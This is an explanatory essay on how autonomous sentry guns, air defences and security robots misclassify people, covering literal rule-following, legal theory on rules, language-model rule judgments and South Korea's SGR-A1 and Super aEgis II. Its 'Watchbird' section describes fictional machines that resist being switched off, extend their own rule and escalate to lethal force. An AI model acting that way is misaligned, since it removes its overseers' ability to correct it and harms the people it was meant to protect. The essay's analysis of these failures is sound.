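# How protective robots mistake people for threats, and why following the rule makes it worse

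## What a protective robot does before it uses force

A protective robot is a machine that senses, judges and acts to guard people, a place or equipment. Used broadly, the term includes automated air defences and sentry guns, which few people would call robots, as well as the wheeled machines that patrol car parks. All of these are difficult to use safely because harmless people and aircraft also come close to guarded places, and some never give the signal that the machine accepts as a sign they are harmless.

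A protective robot works in five steps: detect, classify, challenge, wait and respond. For example, a man wearing headphones might walk towards a gate one evening, where a robot with a camera, a loudspeaker and a gun stands guard. The robot orders him to stop, but he doesn't hear it and keeps walking. What happens to him depends on how the robot carries out the five steps.

Detection is the least troublesome step. A camera, heat sensor or radar picks out something that moves against the background. Air defences have done this with radar since the Second World War. The operating principle has not changed since then, according to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

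Threat classification, the step at which the machine labels a person or object hostile or harmless, is harder. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships at close range, measures whether an object is coming closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and how fast it is moving. It fires only at objects within a preset range of speeds. These measurements don't reveal intention, but that hardly matters against missiles, because few harmless things fly straight at a warship at a missile's speed. For the man at the gate, the same measurements are close to useless. He is approaching the gate at walking pace, as either a delivery driver or an attacker would. Air defence crews can partly make up for this gap with outside knowledge. SIPRI describes how they load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and mark out zones where it is safe to fire. A robot can't be loaded with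 pedestrians' routes in the same way, because pedestrians don't file them in advance.

A classifier can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a harmless person or object labelled hostile, and a miss is a hostile one labelled harmless. Changing a single setting usually makes one error rarer and the other more common. If the designers widen the range of behaviour that counts as hostile, the robot misses fewer attackers but fires at more visitors. The owners of a machine that exists only to protect something will probably fear misses more, which favours settings that produce more false alarms.

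The third step exists because classification from a distance is so weak. In a challenge, the machine or guard demands a sign of harmlessness, for example by asking for a password or radio reply, or by ordering someone to stop. The response it accepts as proof is the compliance signal. At the gate, this is standing still. For aircraft, it is often a coded reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that sends a query to a transponder and treats a correct reply as a sign of a friend. For a soldier, it may be surrender, and some Russian soldiers have surrendered to remotely driven Ukrainian robots. Under the law of war, a fighter who has surrendered, or is captured, wounded or otherwise unable to fight, is *hors de combat*, and nobody may attack him.

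A correct answer to a challenge is good evidence of a friend, but a missing answer is much weaker evidence of an enemy. In practice, as SIPRI notes, identification friend or foe (IFF) systems can positively identify only friends. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be hostile or may have a broken transponder, and the more harmless aircraft there are that also don't answer, the less its silence should count against it.

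The machine then waits, but the time available varies widely. A man walking at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres a second takes 50 seconds to cover 70 metres. Rapier, a British air defence missile, took six seconds from detection to launch. Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at tanks, have so little time that they skip both the challenge and the wait. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the attacker fired from at least 400 metres away. The need for speed is the usual argument for letting a machine decide when to fire, and it is a good argument for incoming rockets but not for pedestrians.

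If the wait ends without a compliance signal, the machine responds, often with an escalation ladder, a fixed sequence of increasingly strong responses, each used if the previous one gets no compliance. At the gate, the ladder might run from a repeated order to a floodlight, a warning shot and finally an aimed shot. This is cautious only if the man can perceive each step. If he missed the first order because of his headphones, he will miss the second and third for the same reason, and the machine will log three refusals even though he never heard an order. A floodlight is more useful than another shout because he can see it.

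Suppose a robot's rule is to fire on anyone who has not stopped after three orders. The rule is meant to keep attackers out, but a robot that shoots a harmless man who didn't stop has still followed it perfectly. This is literal rule-following, which means applying a rule's wording even where that defeats the rule's purpose.

### Where a person can step in

A person can oversee this sequence in two ways. With a human in the loop, the machine may use force only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds "human out of the loop" for weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It notes that the US military sorts weapons mainly by what the operator does, and much less by how sophisticated the technology is.

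The difference matters when the operator does nothing, perhaps because he is looking at another screen or cannot decide in the four seconds he has. An in-the-loop gun then does not fire, but an on-the-loop gun does. If the gun behind the gate is on-the-loop, the walker's silence and the operator's both count in favour of shooting.

Many air defences can run in either mode. The rules of engagement are mostly secret, so SIPRI assumes that last-ditch guns such as Phalanx normally run with a human on the loop. For larger missile systems such as the American Patriot, the choice depends on the threat and the circumstances.

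### Bad sensing, lost messages and wrong rules

When people say that a robot "made a mistake" about someone, they may mean any of three quite different failures.

The sensors can be wrong. If the camera image of an umbrella matches the pattern for a rifle, for example, the robot classifies the man holding the umbrella as a gunman. A better camera or a second sensor of another type would help.

Communication can also fail in either direction. The man may be deaf, or the order may be in a language he does not speak. He may also answer without the robot detecting it, for example by shouting the password into the wind or raising his hands outside the camera's view. Even perfect measurements of his position and speed would not show what he heard or how he tried to reply.

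Finally, the rule can give the wrong answer even when the facts are right. The man might hear the order, understand it, and keep walking because he is carrying an injured child to the only lit building in sight. The robot correctly detects an unarmed adult with a child and correctly records that he did not stop. If its rule treats every failure to stop as hostile, it will still label him a threat, however good its camera is.

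Real cases mix these failures. The headphones keep the message from reaching the man, but he is shot only if the rule counts silence as refusal. Investigators have reason to keep the three failures separate when assigning a cause, because if they stop at the headphones, they will recommend a louder loudspeaker and leave the rule unchanged. Official lists of causes also tend to focus on breakdowns. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, attributes unintended engagements mostly to breakdowns, with causes such as human error, malfunctions, degraded communications and software coding errors. A rule that runs exactly as written, on accurate data, is easy to overlook in such a list because nothing has broken.

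### The machines of 2026

The number of such machines depends on how they are defined. Under the most widely shared definition, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further human input once someone has switched it on. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observe that this covers missile interceptors and even landmines, since the definition requires no particular intelligence. A landmine skips the middle of the five steps, going straight from detecting a weight to responding.

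Automated air defences are by far the most established kind of protective robot. In 2017, SIPRI counted at least 89 countries that had them, 63 of which had more than one type. Active protection systems for vehicles were rarer, with 17 models on record and seven in use. Both are built to shoot at objects, but those objects include aircraft with people inside.

Guns that guard a border against people on foot are much less common. SIPRI found three models. South Korea's SGR-A1 was already out of service. Israel was using Sentry Tech along the Gaza border, and buyers in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were using the South Korean Super aEgis II to guard air bases and other sites. Sentry Tech finds and tracks a person on its own, but a soldier must order it to fire. The Super aEgis II can fire automatically, but its maker reports that every customer has set it to require human confirmation.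 Newer automatic turrets mostly target drones. In 2025 Ukraine presented Sky Sentinel, a machine-gun turret that had shot down an attack drone without human input.

Unarmed security robots decide even less. The K5, an American patrol robot about a metre and a half tall, detects and records, and people respond. In early 2026 its maker, Knightscope, bought a company that supplies human guards to sell robots, remote monitoring and guards as a single service, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Knightscope Acquires Event Risk to Build Managed Security Services Platform* (2026). The robots' results have been modest. Police in Dublin, Ohio, retired a K5 after about a year in a parking garage during which, Inc. Russia (2026) reported, it had not recorded a single offence. San Antonio's airport took a similar robot off patrol because, among other faults, it could not drive in a straight line.

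Robot use is growing fastest on the ground in Ukraine. Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026) reports that the military had contracted more than 22,000 of the vehicles by about the middle of the year, nearly twice the total for 2025. Russia also has ground robots, but the numbers are uncertain. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports both that claim and the Ukrainian General Staff's tally of 3,213 since 2022.

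These figures are weak evidence about machines that choose whom to shoot. The vast majority of the Ukrainian missions are supply runs. Of more than 111,000 missions from January to August, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* (2026) counted only dozens of assaults by turreted robots, which an operator drives by remote control. The armed share seems to be growing. In November Russian sources described an attack near Lyman with 28 armed ground robots, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* (2026). The closest thing to a robot sentry in this war is a vehicle with a machine gun that, according to the Ukrainian army, held a front-line position for 45 days, with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* makes clear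 that this vehicle was also remote-controlled.

The limited autonomy these robots have is mostly for perception and driving. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes highlighting enemy positions for an operator as a typical function. In late November a Ukrainian unit reported the first autonomous combat mission by a ground robot, which travelled nearly 20 kilometres without human intervention. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* (2026) describes the vehicle steering itself along a route that soldiers had scanned beforehand with a laser, but does not mention it selecting a target.

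US policy has long treated targeting people as a special case. Until 2023, the Department of Defense directive allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend manned bases and vehicles against sudden attacks, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version exempts certain supervised defensive systems from senior review if they target equipment and not personnel, according to Breaking Defense. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. US targeting doctrine, revised in April, now describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, which shifts people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, according to NDTV's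 *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026).

There is little public evidence of a fully autonomous robot attacking a person it had misclassified. In most documented cases, a person made the final decision or could have stopped the attack. Libya may be an exception. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites reports to the UN Security Council that autonomous drones tracked and attacked retreating forces there, although those drones were not guarding anything.

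Having a person present also provides less protection than it seems to. SIPRI gives the example of a warship whose crew shot down an airliner that their system had tracked correctly, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that combat can make human control "more theoretical than real". Jamming can cut the operator off altogether, and designers have responded to that in opposite ways. Israel's Trophy, an active protection system, reportedly shuts down on an unmanned vehicle that loses contact with its operator. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes other weapons that switch to autonomous operation when they lose contact, so that the mission can continue.

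## "Watchbird": a machine told to stop all murder

Real accidents rarely show the effect of a bad rule alone, because a radar fault or a lost message is usually involved too. Fiction can leave those out. In *Watchbird*, the science fiction writer Robert Sheckley (1953) imagined thousands of flying machines built to prevent murder. He spelled out their instructions, so readers can check that most of the disaster follows from them, though an invented story is no evidence of how often such failures happen.

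In the story, scientists discover that most people who are about to kill give off a distinctive brain wave and unusual gland secretions. Police can't reach the scene in time when the detector is in a station, so engineers put one in a watchbird, a winged machine that patrols on its own and stops the attacker with an electric shock. Because some murderers don't give off the signs, the detector alone would stop only about 70 per cent of murders. To catch the rest, the makers add learning circuits, and each watchbird transmits whatever it learns to all the others. Gelsen, one of the seven manufacturers, is uneasy about these circuits. A government official replies that holding the machines back would be unfair to the innocent people who would die.

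### Five conditions and what follows from them

Gelsen's chief engineer, Macintyre, lists the conditions built into the machines:

1. The purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is an act of violence in which one living organism does any of the following to another: "breaking, mangling, maltreating or otherwise stopping the functions".
3. Most murderers show certain chemical and electrical changes.
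4. Some living organisms commit murder without showing them.
5. The machine can detect these by using data that fit the definition in condition 2.

Macintyre thinks this is foolproof. Condition 3 ties the alarm to a brain wave that murderers produce and butchers presumably don't. Conditions 4 and 5 remove that tie, because any act that fits the definition is now enough to trigger the alarm. The alarm then depends entirely on the wording of condition 2, which mattered much less when the brain wave was required. Condition 2 does not mention human beings, law, intention or consent, and it does not define "living organism".

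The machines work well at first. One knocks down a panicking robber who is about to shoot a grocer. Another stops a hired killer who feels nothing about his work and so gives off no signs. He keeps trying to aim, and its third shock kills him. Violent crime falls by half, then further.

The first false alarm is over a slaughterhouse worker, because he is a living organism stopping the functions of another, the animal. Gelsen answers that the meat packers should mechanise, which would satisfy the wording because condition 2 requires a living killer.

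Next a watchbird gets into a prison and knocks down the warden as he reaches for the switch of the electric chair. A guard shouts that the execution isn't murder, but under condition 2 it is, because people are deliberately killing a person and the definition makes no exception for the state. The definition also covers a surgeon's first incision, because it breaks a living body, whatever its purpose. The watchbird drives the surgeon off, and the patient dies.

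The term "living organism" also covers creatures as small as insects. An old man stalks a fly with a rolled newspaper, and a watchbird gives him a mild shock that is too much for his weak heart.

The manufacturers now try to switch the machines off, one at a time, when they come in for their weekly check. After one plant shuts down some of its watchbirds, the others register that a living organism has stopped something that moved, sensed and reacted. Nobody had specified that watchbirds were not alive, so switching one off now counts as murder. An engineer who tries it is knocked unconscious, and the machines stop coming in. Gelsen protests that they have no sense of self-preservation. Nobody built one into them, but they defend themselves under the same rule by which they defend cattle.

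A driver called Jackson pulls over for a nap, and when he reaches to switch off the ignition, a watchbird knocks him back in his seat. If a running metal machine is alive, so is a car, and turning the key would stop its functions. By the same reasoning, Gelsen's mechanised slaughterhouse would no longer be a way around the ban on killing, because a machine could now commit murder.

In each of these cases, the machine correctly detects the scalpel, the newspaper or the hand on the key. The people can only stop what they are doing. Jackson tells the watchbird that a car isn't alive, but the machine has no challenge step and accepts no spoken answer. Nobody else can overrule it either, because the watchbirds have no central control and nobody monitors them.

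Widening the definition of murder makes the watchbirds raise more false alarms and also miss more real murders. More false alarms usually come with fewer misses, but there are only a few thousand watchbirds, and they are busy guarding cars and attacking spiders. A police captain reports more murder than ever before.

### Why the shocks become lethal

The original directives let a watchbird kill a murderer if all other means have failed. A watchbird escalates in this way against the hired killer, who ignores two shocks and is killed by the third. Later the machines apply the same provision to the whole country. Their records show that murder has risen enormously since they went into service, so they conclude that mild shocks have failed and start shocking to kill.

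The recorded number of murders rises because the watchbirds compare counts made under different definitions of murder. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city had 100 murders a month before the watchbirds and has 25 now. If the watchbirds then start counting cattle, and the slaughterhouses kill 5,000 a month, the recorded total becomes 5,025. That is about fifty times the old figure, even though murders of people have fallen by three-quarters. Recounting the earlier month under the new definition would give 5,100, so the total has fallen slightly.

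The change also means that the watchbirds no longer start with mild shocks. A farmer who tries to cut hay for the first time gets a lethal shock at once, because the watchbirds treat other people's behaviour as proof that mild ones don't work.

Meanwhile the watchbirds cause deaths that they don't count. Farmers can't harvest, cattle starve in their pens, and a fisherman complains that he can't feed his family. Condition 2 covers only acts of violence, and Sheckley points out that starvation is an omission, so the machines ignore it. Their figures include many harmless acts but leave out a famine, so collecting more of the same data could never provide evidence against what they were doing.

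Once watchbirds count as living organisms, a watchbird that electrocutes a farmer meets condition 2 itself, so the others should attack it, but they never do. The permission to kill murderers seems to act as an unstated exception that favours the machines.

### Would exceptions have fixed it?

Macintyre wants to add exceptions by telling the machines that some things that look like murder are not murder. Gelsen replies that they would first have to know what murder is, and why, and that "if we knew that, we wouldn't need the watchbirds".

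Macintyre's case is stronger than the story makes it seem. Adding the word "human" before "living organism" in condition 2 would prevent most of the failures, because the watchbirds would no longer treat the slaughterman, the old man, the driver and the repair crew as murderers.

The executioner and the surgeon are harder cases. The word "unlawful" would excuse the executioner, but the machine would then have to apply the law, including the law of self-defence. That complicates even the first success, because the grocer was walking towards the robber and threatening to break every bone in his body. An exception for surgery needs the patient's consent, or some substitute when he is unconscious, and a way to tell a surgeon from a murderer with a scalpel. These exceptions rely on words about as hard to apply as "murder".

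Gelsen is right that good exceptions require an understanding of murder, but it doesn't follow that this understanding would make watchbirds unnecessary. The police in the story know well enough what murder is and still arrive too late to stop it, so the machines would be needed even if a good definition made them safer. The makers' worst mistake was arguably releasing thousands of learning machines before anyone had tested whether the definition would treat a butcher as a murderer. By the time they wanted to correct the definition, the machines were treating correction as murder too.

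Gelsen proposes letting the watchbirds wear out, but this would take six months to a year in the middle of a famine, and the government refuses. The manufacturers instead repeat the mistake by rushing out Hawks, armoured machines that hunt watchbirds and also have learning circuits and no restrictions. The story ends as a Hawk discovers that there are other living organisms to kill.

### "No vehicles in the park"

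Legal philosophers have a famous dispute about the same difficulty, which began with H. L. A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). Hart considered a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. A judge can simply apply the rule in the core cases, but logic can't settle the debatable ones, because it doesn't determine how to classify things. Somebody has to decide whether the word covers the case and take responsibility for the consequences.

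Hart also described how a judge might decide badly, by picking out some features of a standard vehicle (it normally runs on land, can carry a person and can propel itself) and treating them as the test of a vehicle everywhere. The judge would then ban an electric toy car and admit a bicycle, whatever the social consequences. Hart thought one might as well toss a penny. The watchbirds go wrong in much the same way, because someone noted that an ordinary murder involves stopping the functions of a living thing and made that feature the whole test.

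Lon Fuller argued in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that even clear cases don't depend on a rule's words alone. Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park, and some local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal there as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary standard, yet it hardly seems to be what the rule is meant to keep out. Fuller thought cars were an easy case only because we can see what the rule "is aiming at in general". A noisy car defeats that aim, whether it is to keep the park quiet or to keep it safe.

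Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who nodded off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. They also arrest a man who brought a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined only the second man would really be unfaithful to the law.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, prefers the station example because the passenger was undeniably asleep, while one can dispute whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle. But he thinks both examples count against Fuller's theory of language. The truck is a problem only because the word "vehicle" covers it before anyone asks about the rule's purpose. Nobody would worry that the rule forbids a memorial bed of poppies. On this view, words often have a clear meaning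 that sometimes gives a bad result. One of Schauer's examples, from the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, resembles Sheckley's story: a surgeon performs an emergency operation in the street and so breaks a law against drawing blood there.

Hart later conceded that a legal system could identify the clear cases by a rule's purpose as well as by its wording. That leaves open whether it should, and Schauer defends following rules as written. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it fits its purpose badly. A restaurant's "No dogs" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear. If the staff set the rule aside whenever it gives a poor result, it is only a rule of thumb.

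*An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) summarises some of Schauer's reasons for accepting the poor results of following a rule's text. Following the text is faster and takes fewer resources. It may also be more accurate overall, because people who look for the best outcome in every case often get it wrong. Schauer also argues that we sometimes have to accept a bad result to deny judges, bureaucrats or police officers the power to rewrite a rule in favour of what they think best, "perhaps mistakenly", as he puts it.

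### "Stop anyone without the password"

A guard at a gate might be given the rule "stop anyone without the password". In Hart's terms, a stranger who hears the challenge and admits that he doesn't know the password is a clear case. A visitor who gives yesterday's password is a doubtful case, and so is a man with no voice who holds up the right word on a card, because "without the password" might mean not knowing it or not saying it. A human guard decides such cases on the spot, but a robot's programmer has decided them months earlier, perhaps by choosing how closely a sound must match a recording, and may never have noticed that this was a decision about people. Hart's demand that someone take responsibility for the classification applies to that programmer too.

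Fuller's approach helps when a colonel whom the guard has known for years forgets the password. The rule's wording applies to him, but its purpose is to keep attackers out, and he isn't one. An enemy who has overheard the password is the opposite case, much like the man with the blanket. A guard who followed Fuller would admit the colonel and stop the enemy.

Schauer's argument supports the guard who stops both the colonel and the stranger. A competent attacker would also have a plausible story. The commander may have chosen a password because guards are poor judges of faces and stories at night, and a guard who makes exceptions is using discretion the commander chose not to give. The case for withholding that discretion is even stronger if the guard is a machine whose judgement nobody has tested.

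But the argument assumes that people know about the rule, and at a gate they may not. In Schauer's own example, a family in a pickup truck see the "No Vehicles" sign at the park entrance and turn round. A man who can't hear the challenge over his headphones gets no such warning.

The bad results must also be bearable. In 1978 the US Supreme Court enforced the plain words of the Endangered Species Act to protect a three-inch fish, at a cost of millions of dollars, and Congress amended the Act the same year. A colonel kept waiting in the cold can complain in the morning, but changing the rule later won't help him if the guard shoots him. How far we should accept Schauer's defence for a guard at the gate therefore depends largely on whether "stop" means delay or kill.

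One compromise is to let a guard spare someone the rule covers but never use force on someone it doesn't. In a similar case, Schauer notes that admitting a guide dog despite a "no dogs" rule seems to claim less authority than stretching the rule to cover bears and pigs. The watchbirds, by contrast, only ever widened their rule. Schauer warns, however, that preferring exceptions to extensions assumes a view about which mistakes are worse, and an owner who mainly fears intruders may not share it.

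A robot given a purpose, such as "keep attackers out", instead of a password rule would still need a definition of "attacker". The watchbirds were built to stop murder and did so tirelessly, but they relied on a bad definition of murder. If the robot's definition of an attacker is "someone who approaches and doesn't answer", the forgetful colonel is in as much danger as he was under the password rule. Any purpose written into a machine can cover too much or too little, which is one reason some researchers want machines to remain unsure of their purpose and to ask.

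### How people and language models weigh wording against purpose

People also have to choose between a rule's wording and its purpose, and they usually manage without a theory. In the first of four studies by Struchiner and colleagues, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant that banned dogs after one had run about and barked at customers. They then judged cases such as a quiet dog that passes for a teddy bear, a stuffed dog and a dog in a pig costume. Across the studies, people considered both the wording and the purpose but gave the wording more weight. How blameworthy the person in the case was affected their spontaneous judgments but not their analytical ones.

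In a later experiment, from 2023, Brian Flanagan and colleagues found that people applied rules more literally when they had more time. Some participants had to decide within four seconds whether someone had broken a rule, while others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. In the hurried group, a breach of the rule's wording raised the share of "yes" answers by roughly 48 percentage points, and a breach of its purpose raised it by 39. In the delayed group, the figures were 66 and 24.

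This is mildly encouraging for human guards, who often have only seconds to act. But the participants were reading short stories in safety and did not have to decide whether to shoot. A frightened guard may forget the rule's purpose or decide that it is to protect himself.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now make similar judgements. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, revised in August 2026, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) compared 13 models with people on rules that included "no vehicles in the park". To rule out memorised answers, they wrote new stories after the first four models had been trained. On a seven-point scale, violating a rule's wording raised the ratings of 115 people by about 3.1 points with the old stories and 2.8 with the new ones. It raised the four models' ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points with the old stories and 2.6 to 3.5 with the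 new. Violating a rule's purpose also raised the models' ratings, by 1.7 to 3.2 points depending on the model and the stories. Both wording and purpose also affected the ratings of newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and for most of them extra reasoning made no detectable difference.

A system with this ability would be unlikely to mistake swatting a fly for murder, so Sheckley's particular disaster now looks avoidable. But the experiment was easier than guard duty because the stories included the facts and the purpose of the rule, whereas a robot at a gate has to work out from a camera and a microphone whether the man is a colonel.

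The models' answers were also more uniform than people's. Ratings from two of the first four, Claude 3 and GPT-4o, varied only about half as much as human ratings, even though Nunes and colleagues had adjusted the settings to match the variation in human answers. A hundred human guards will probably disagree about a doubtful visitor, and some will let him through, but a hundred robots running the same model may all make the same mistake, as the watchbirds did once one faulty inference had reached the whole network.

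## The Korean border sentry and the missing password

South Korea built a gun that followed a rule much like "stop anyone without the password". The SGR-A1 is a stationary sentry gun built to guard the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), a strip about 250 kilometres long and four kilometres wide between the two Koreas. Samsung Techwin, then Samsung's defence subsidiary, developed it with Korea University. The government unveiled it in September 2006, and the commerce minister said it could replace soldiers in front-line units, according to Redmond Magazine's *S. Korea Unveils Armed Robot Guards* (2006).

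The gun finds people with low-light cameras, heat detectors and motion detectors. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) describes software that distinguishes humans from animals and other objects. The Commerce Ministry claimed that the gun could tell people from vehicles at two kilometres by day and one kilometre by night, while *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) gives two miles and one mile for spotting a target. The main weapon is a Daewoo K3 light machine gun, which has a range of 800 metres according to Velez-Green. The gun could also fire rubber bullets, and Army Technology mentions a 40-millimetre grenade launcher on the version the army tested in 2010.

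### A zone where everyone counts as an enemy

The SGR-A1 barely needs to classify threats once it has detected a person. Lin, Abney and Bekey explain in *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), a report for the US Navy's research office, that the system treats any person entering the zone as an enemy, so it doesn't have to separate friend from foe.

Velez-Green defends this choice. He argues that the zone is so heavily fortified that no civilians live or work in it, and that most North Korean refugees take the long route through China, Laos and Thailand, so anyone who gets within range of the gun is probably a soldier. But "most" implies that some refugees try to cross directly. StrategyPage (2010), a military news site that gives no sources for its account, reported that North Korean soldiers had last made incursions in 2006, and that in 2009 a South Korean man fleeing arrest had crossed the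 zone to ask for asylum in the North. His was one of three crossings, which are far too few to estimate a rate from.

Although everyone in the zone is supposed to be an enemy, the gun probably asks for a password because South Korean patrols also move around near the border. As usually described, it demands an access code and can respond with an alarm, rubber bullets or live fire if nobody gives the right one within a short time. The ministry's press release presented the password as a way to identify an enemy but, like an aircraft's transponder reply, it can only identify a friend. A refugee or a lost farmer would fail the test in the same way as a commando.

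The ministry said the password also worked only within ten metres. The machine gun had a range of 800 metres, so a patrol returning at an ordinary walking pace would spend more than nine minutes within range before it could give the password. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether something else protected the patrol during that time, such as a radio call to the command centre, or whether the gun was not supposed to fire at long range without further checks.

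Accounts differ on whether the gun could speak. The Register (2007), a British technology news site, found no sign of speakers, microphones or a warning before firing. Samsung Techwin's brochure, *SGR Series*, lists an "acoustic device" that can carry spoken warnings or emit a very loud alarm. By 2010, a soldier was apparently speaking through the gun. Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border* describes a procedure in which the gun raises an alarm at a command centre, an operator talks to the person through the gun's audio and video link, and commanders decide whether to shoot.

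The gun's service record is just as patchy. StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008) reports that South Korea halted plans to replace human guards along parts of the border after the sensors failed, in a year-long test, to detect refugees or North Korean troops trying to cross. In 2010 several outlets reported that the guns were on the DMZ. SIPRI maintains that South Korea never deployed them inside the zone, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there, and that the army tested them in Afghanistan and Iraq instead. The disagreement may partly be about where the zone ends, since Army Technology places the 2010 trial at a guard post on its southern side.

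### Could it fire by itself?

Lin and colleagues state that a soldier can fire the gun, or the robot can fire it itself in a "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". Velez-Green agrees that the gun could probably run with a human on the loop, and cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several large news organisations as well as the Navy report. He also cites Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team and said in 2007 that the ultimate decision about shooting "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green infers that the robot must be able to make that decision. The word "should" is weak evidence for this, because an engineer might equally use it to explain why he left the ability out.

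Samsung Techwin denied that the gun had an automatic mode. It told *Popular Science* in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". The company had a motive to deny it. According to the arms control campaigner Peter Asaro, the South Koreans "got a lot of bad press" over killer robots on their border. The denial is weak evidence because Samsung would probably have made it whether or not the mode existed.

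Better evidence comes from organizations with no reason to protect the company. Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, called the gun a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon but said it fired only on a human's command. SIPRI likewise concluded that the gun could only alert an operator, and that each one needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. The guns the army tested in 2010 therefore probably needed a human order to fire, though an earlier prototype may have had an automatic mode. None of these accounts describes the SGR-A1 shooting anyone.

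Having a human give the order to fire doesn't necessarily make the rule better. An operator who cannot identify an intruder over the audio or video link can order the gun to fire, according to a news article that shikaisi quotes in *South Korea Deploys Killer Robot In DMZ*, a post on the discussion site Slashdot. An operator who used that permission freely would treat a missing answer as proof of hostility, just as an automatic gun would.

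Velez-Green prefers the automatic mode. Seoul is only 35 miles from the zone, and operators who must approve every shot might be overwhelmed if North Korean troops attacked in waves or at several points at once. A gun that fires without approval would make an invasion less likely to succeed and so, he argues, less likely to happen. He accepts the main drawback, which is that an operator who sees the gun fire on the wrong person can switch it off in time to save the next victim but probably not the first. His argument is strongest for an invasion, when almost everyone in front of the gun is a soldier. It gives much less reason to leave the automatic mode on during a quiet night when one person walks towards the fence.

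### The Super aEgis II and a password for the operator

A second South Korean company, DODAAM, openly built the kind of weapon Samsung denied building. According to SIPRI, its Super aEgis II, which came out in 2010, was originally designed to carry out every step alone, including firing. New Atlas' *DoDAMM's Super aEgis 2* described its automatic mode as "firing first and asking questions later". The robot detects human-sized targets at three kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres at night, and it can question and warn people through a speech interface. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* lists a heavy machine gun, a grenade launcher and portable anti-aircraft missiles among its weapons.

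SIPRI reports that prospective buyers were worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM redesigned the gun with three modes: in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. In the first mode, an operator must enter a password to unlock the trigger and then give a manual command to shoot. Asian Scientist's *Hello, World! Meet 10 Made-In-Asia Robots* (2017) similarly reports that the password was meant to calm fears that the gun would open fire by itself without warning.

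A person facing the SGR-A1 has to give the password, and failing to do so counts against him. The Super aEgis II, in its first mode, instead requires a password from its operator and stays locked without it.

But the safeguard is only a setting, and a customer under attack could presumably switch to one of the other two modes. Asaro made the general point in Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024): "How these systems actually wind up being used is not necessarily how they're built".

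The customers had good reason to worry about mistakes. All the sentry guns that SIPRI studied recognise people mainly by heat and movement, so they can't tell a civilian from a soldier. DODAAM was reportedly working on software that would look for a friendly or enemy uniform, and the gun can supposedly sense explosives under a person's clothes. Without such evidence, the person's response to the challenge is almost the only sign of whether they are a threat.

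### What silence proves

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a hostile person fails to give the password 99 per cent of the time, and a harmless person fails 5 per cent of the time, perhaps because he didn't hear the order. Even with a test this good, a person who fails isn't necessarily almost certain to be hostile, because the probability also depends on how many of the people challenged are hostile.

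That conclusion leaves out the base rate, the share of entrants who are hostile. For example, two places might each have 100,000 entrants, with 1 in 1,000 hostile at the first and 9 in 10 at the second.

| Invented figures | 1 in 1,000 hostile | 9 in 10 hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile entrants | 100 | 90,000 |
| Hostile entrants who fail the challenge | 99 | 89,100 |
| Harmless entrants | 99,900 | 10,000 |
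| Harmless entrants who fail the challenge | 4,995 | 500 |
| Chance that someone who fails is hostile | 1.9% | 99.4% |

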